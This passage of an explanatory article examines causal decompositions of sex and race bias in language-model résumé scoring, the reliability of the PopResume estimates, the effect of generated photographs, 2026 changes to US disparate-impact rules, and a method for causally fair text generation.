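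Surnames predict race much less reliably than first names predict sex, so poor overlap should affect the race estimates less, and their intervals are narrower. But 23 of those intervals still exclude zero. Poor overlap alone doesn't easily explain this, and coarse categories are the likelier cause.

Any error in the estimated direct effect also distorts the indirect effect, because both are calculated from the average score of men with women's qualifications, names and addresses. If that average is estimated 3 points too high, the direct effect is 3 points too high and the indirect effect 3 points too low, while the total doesn't change. Gemini's scores for accountants appear to show this. The estimated direct effect is 5.3 points in men's favour and the indirect effect is −4.2, for a total of 1.1. If the true direct effect is zero, the whole 1.1 is indirect.

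The six evaluations in which a small total effect seemed to hide larger, opposing direct and indirect effects all used résumés without photographs. In each of them, one of the two effects is zero, so the effects can't cancel. Direct and indirect effects can cancel in other cases, as they nearly did for Finland in the money-laundering audit.

The estimates of the total effects are much more reliable, because they require adjusting only for the confounders, not names. The estimate of the effect through qualifications is probably more reliable too, since each comparison keeps the names the same and part of the error cancels. For Mistral's scores of teachers, the interval for this effect is 0.9 points wide, compared with 4.4 for the effect through name and address. The 53 evaluations with both indirect effects are therefore less certain than they look, mainly because of the effect through name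 and address.

Using all seven levels of education would be a simple improvement, but using full names would not help, because hardly any men and women share one. A better approach would be to measure the effect of names directly instead of estimating it. In PopResume a first name depends only on sex and age, so an auditor could take a woman's profile, give it a name from the men's list, and have the model score the new résumé. The average change in score would be the effect of the first name, and calculating it would not require weights or men who really have women's names. Yu and colleagues suggest testing their method on models with a bias planted along a known path. Their résumés without photographs already provide a test of this kind for the direct effect.

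### What photographs change

When the résumé includes a photograph, a direct effect is possible, because the image depends on sex and race and isn't among the mediators. Yu and colleagues generated a portrait for each applicant from their age, race and sex. They report that adding the photographs noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The most extreme case is InternVL's scoring of construction labourers, where the direct effect of sex rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points in men's favour.

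Some of the changes in the other pairs may be noise from the problems above, so comparing total effects is more reliable. The two versions of each résumé differ only in the photograph, so any change in the total effect must come from adding it. For InternVL, the total effect among construction labourers rose from 0.1 to 7.2 points, which confirms the result. GPT-4o's scores changed less, but in all five occupations they moved 0.4 to 0.6 points in favour of applicants who weren't White.

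These are effects of the generated portraits, which may differ in more than sex and race. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control hairstyle or glasses. The ages they requested also differed from an age-estimation program's guesses by 6.6 years on average.

### Who decides which path is legitimate

The split between qualifications and proxies follows American employment law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional procedure, in which plaintiffs first show that a specific policy causes a significant disparity. The employer then responds that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A common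 test for the disparity, the four-fifths rule, is whether any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Path-specific effects are meant to add the causal information that this test lacks.

However, the estimate doesn't show whether a path is legitimate. A path through education, for example, isn't necessarily job-related. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the doctrine, the Supreme Court rejected a high-school diploma requirement because the employer hadn't shown that it related to the work. The screening model must also use qualifications sensibly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that many models could not consistently choose the clearly better candidate from a pair of résumés. An employer using such a model would struggle to defend a disparity as the result of qualifications.

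Addresses are also ambiguous, because an employer might reasonably prefer someone who lives nearby. PopResume's documentation lists the applicant's state as both a proxy and a confounder, and the region as a confounder. As with zip codes, this choice can change the total effect. Yu and colleagues say that their categories are one possible choice, and that fairness depends on legal and social context.

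In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Under the opinion, according to Knappenberger, employers would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, object to treating selection procedures as "presumptively job-related". They also say that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined.

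The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that tell employers how to show that a selection procedure is job-related. National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. But workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal and state law, as Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* points out.

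A lower bar for business necessity would let defendants justify more of a model's total effect without changing the effect. Under the Justice Department's opinion, plaintiffs would also need stronger proof that the challenged practice caused the disparity, so separating causal paths could become more useful to them.

### Removing chosen effects from generated text

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, October 2026) uses the same kind of decomposition to control what a language model writes. In one example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies each person's sex and age, and the model writes a story that includes education, employment and salary. The analyst wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but accepts differences that arise through education.

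The method works around the language model and doesn't retrain it:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. The program estimates how those variables are related in survey data.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove and which mediators to exempt as business necessity.
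5. The program adjusts the population data to remove those effects, draws the missing values and puts them in the prompt as fixed facts for the story.

The adjustment in step 5 preserves people's ranks. If a woman's salary is at the 60th percentile for women of her age with her education and job, she gets the salary at the 60th percentile for comparable men. This involves the same sort of untestable assumption about individuals as the law-school models.

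Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models, three national surveys and a simulated population. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, also read all the stories and recorded each person's attributes. When they removed all three kinds of effect, the average gap between groups in the final attribute of each story, such as salary or diabetes, fell from 6.6 to 0.5 percentage points. In the simulated population, the gap in low salaries fell from 9.3 to about 4.1 points with education exempt, and the analyst had chosen to allow much of the remaining gap. Removal was less complete in this test, since a direct effect that should have disappeared fell only from 6.7 to 2.3 points.

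The method also handles requests in the opposite direction, such as for the sex of a 40-year-old with a given degree, job and salary. If the user removes every effect of sex, the answer depends only on age, because education, employment and salary no longer carry information about sex.

These tests use an estimator from the same family as PopResume's, and it failed more obviously. For stories in which one model chose the person's race or sex after seeing survey probabilities in its prompt, the average error in the gap was 1,076 percentage points, although a gap between two percentages can't exceed 100. Okanović and colleagues trace the figure to one unstable estimate under weak overlap and warn against interpreting it as a real disparity. A bad estimate of 3 or 5 points, the scale of PopResume's results, would be harder to notice.

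The stories almost always contain the values the program set. Across the four models, the reader recovered 98.7% to 99.99% of them. But the language model still determines how to describe the person. It could give a man and a woman the same degree and salary but call one decisive and the other empathetic, and the measured effects would still be close to zero.
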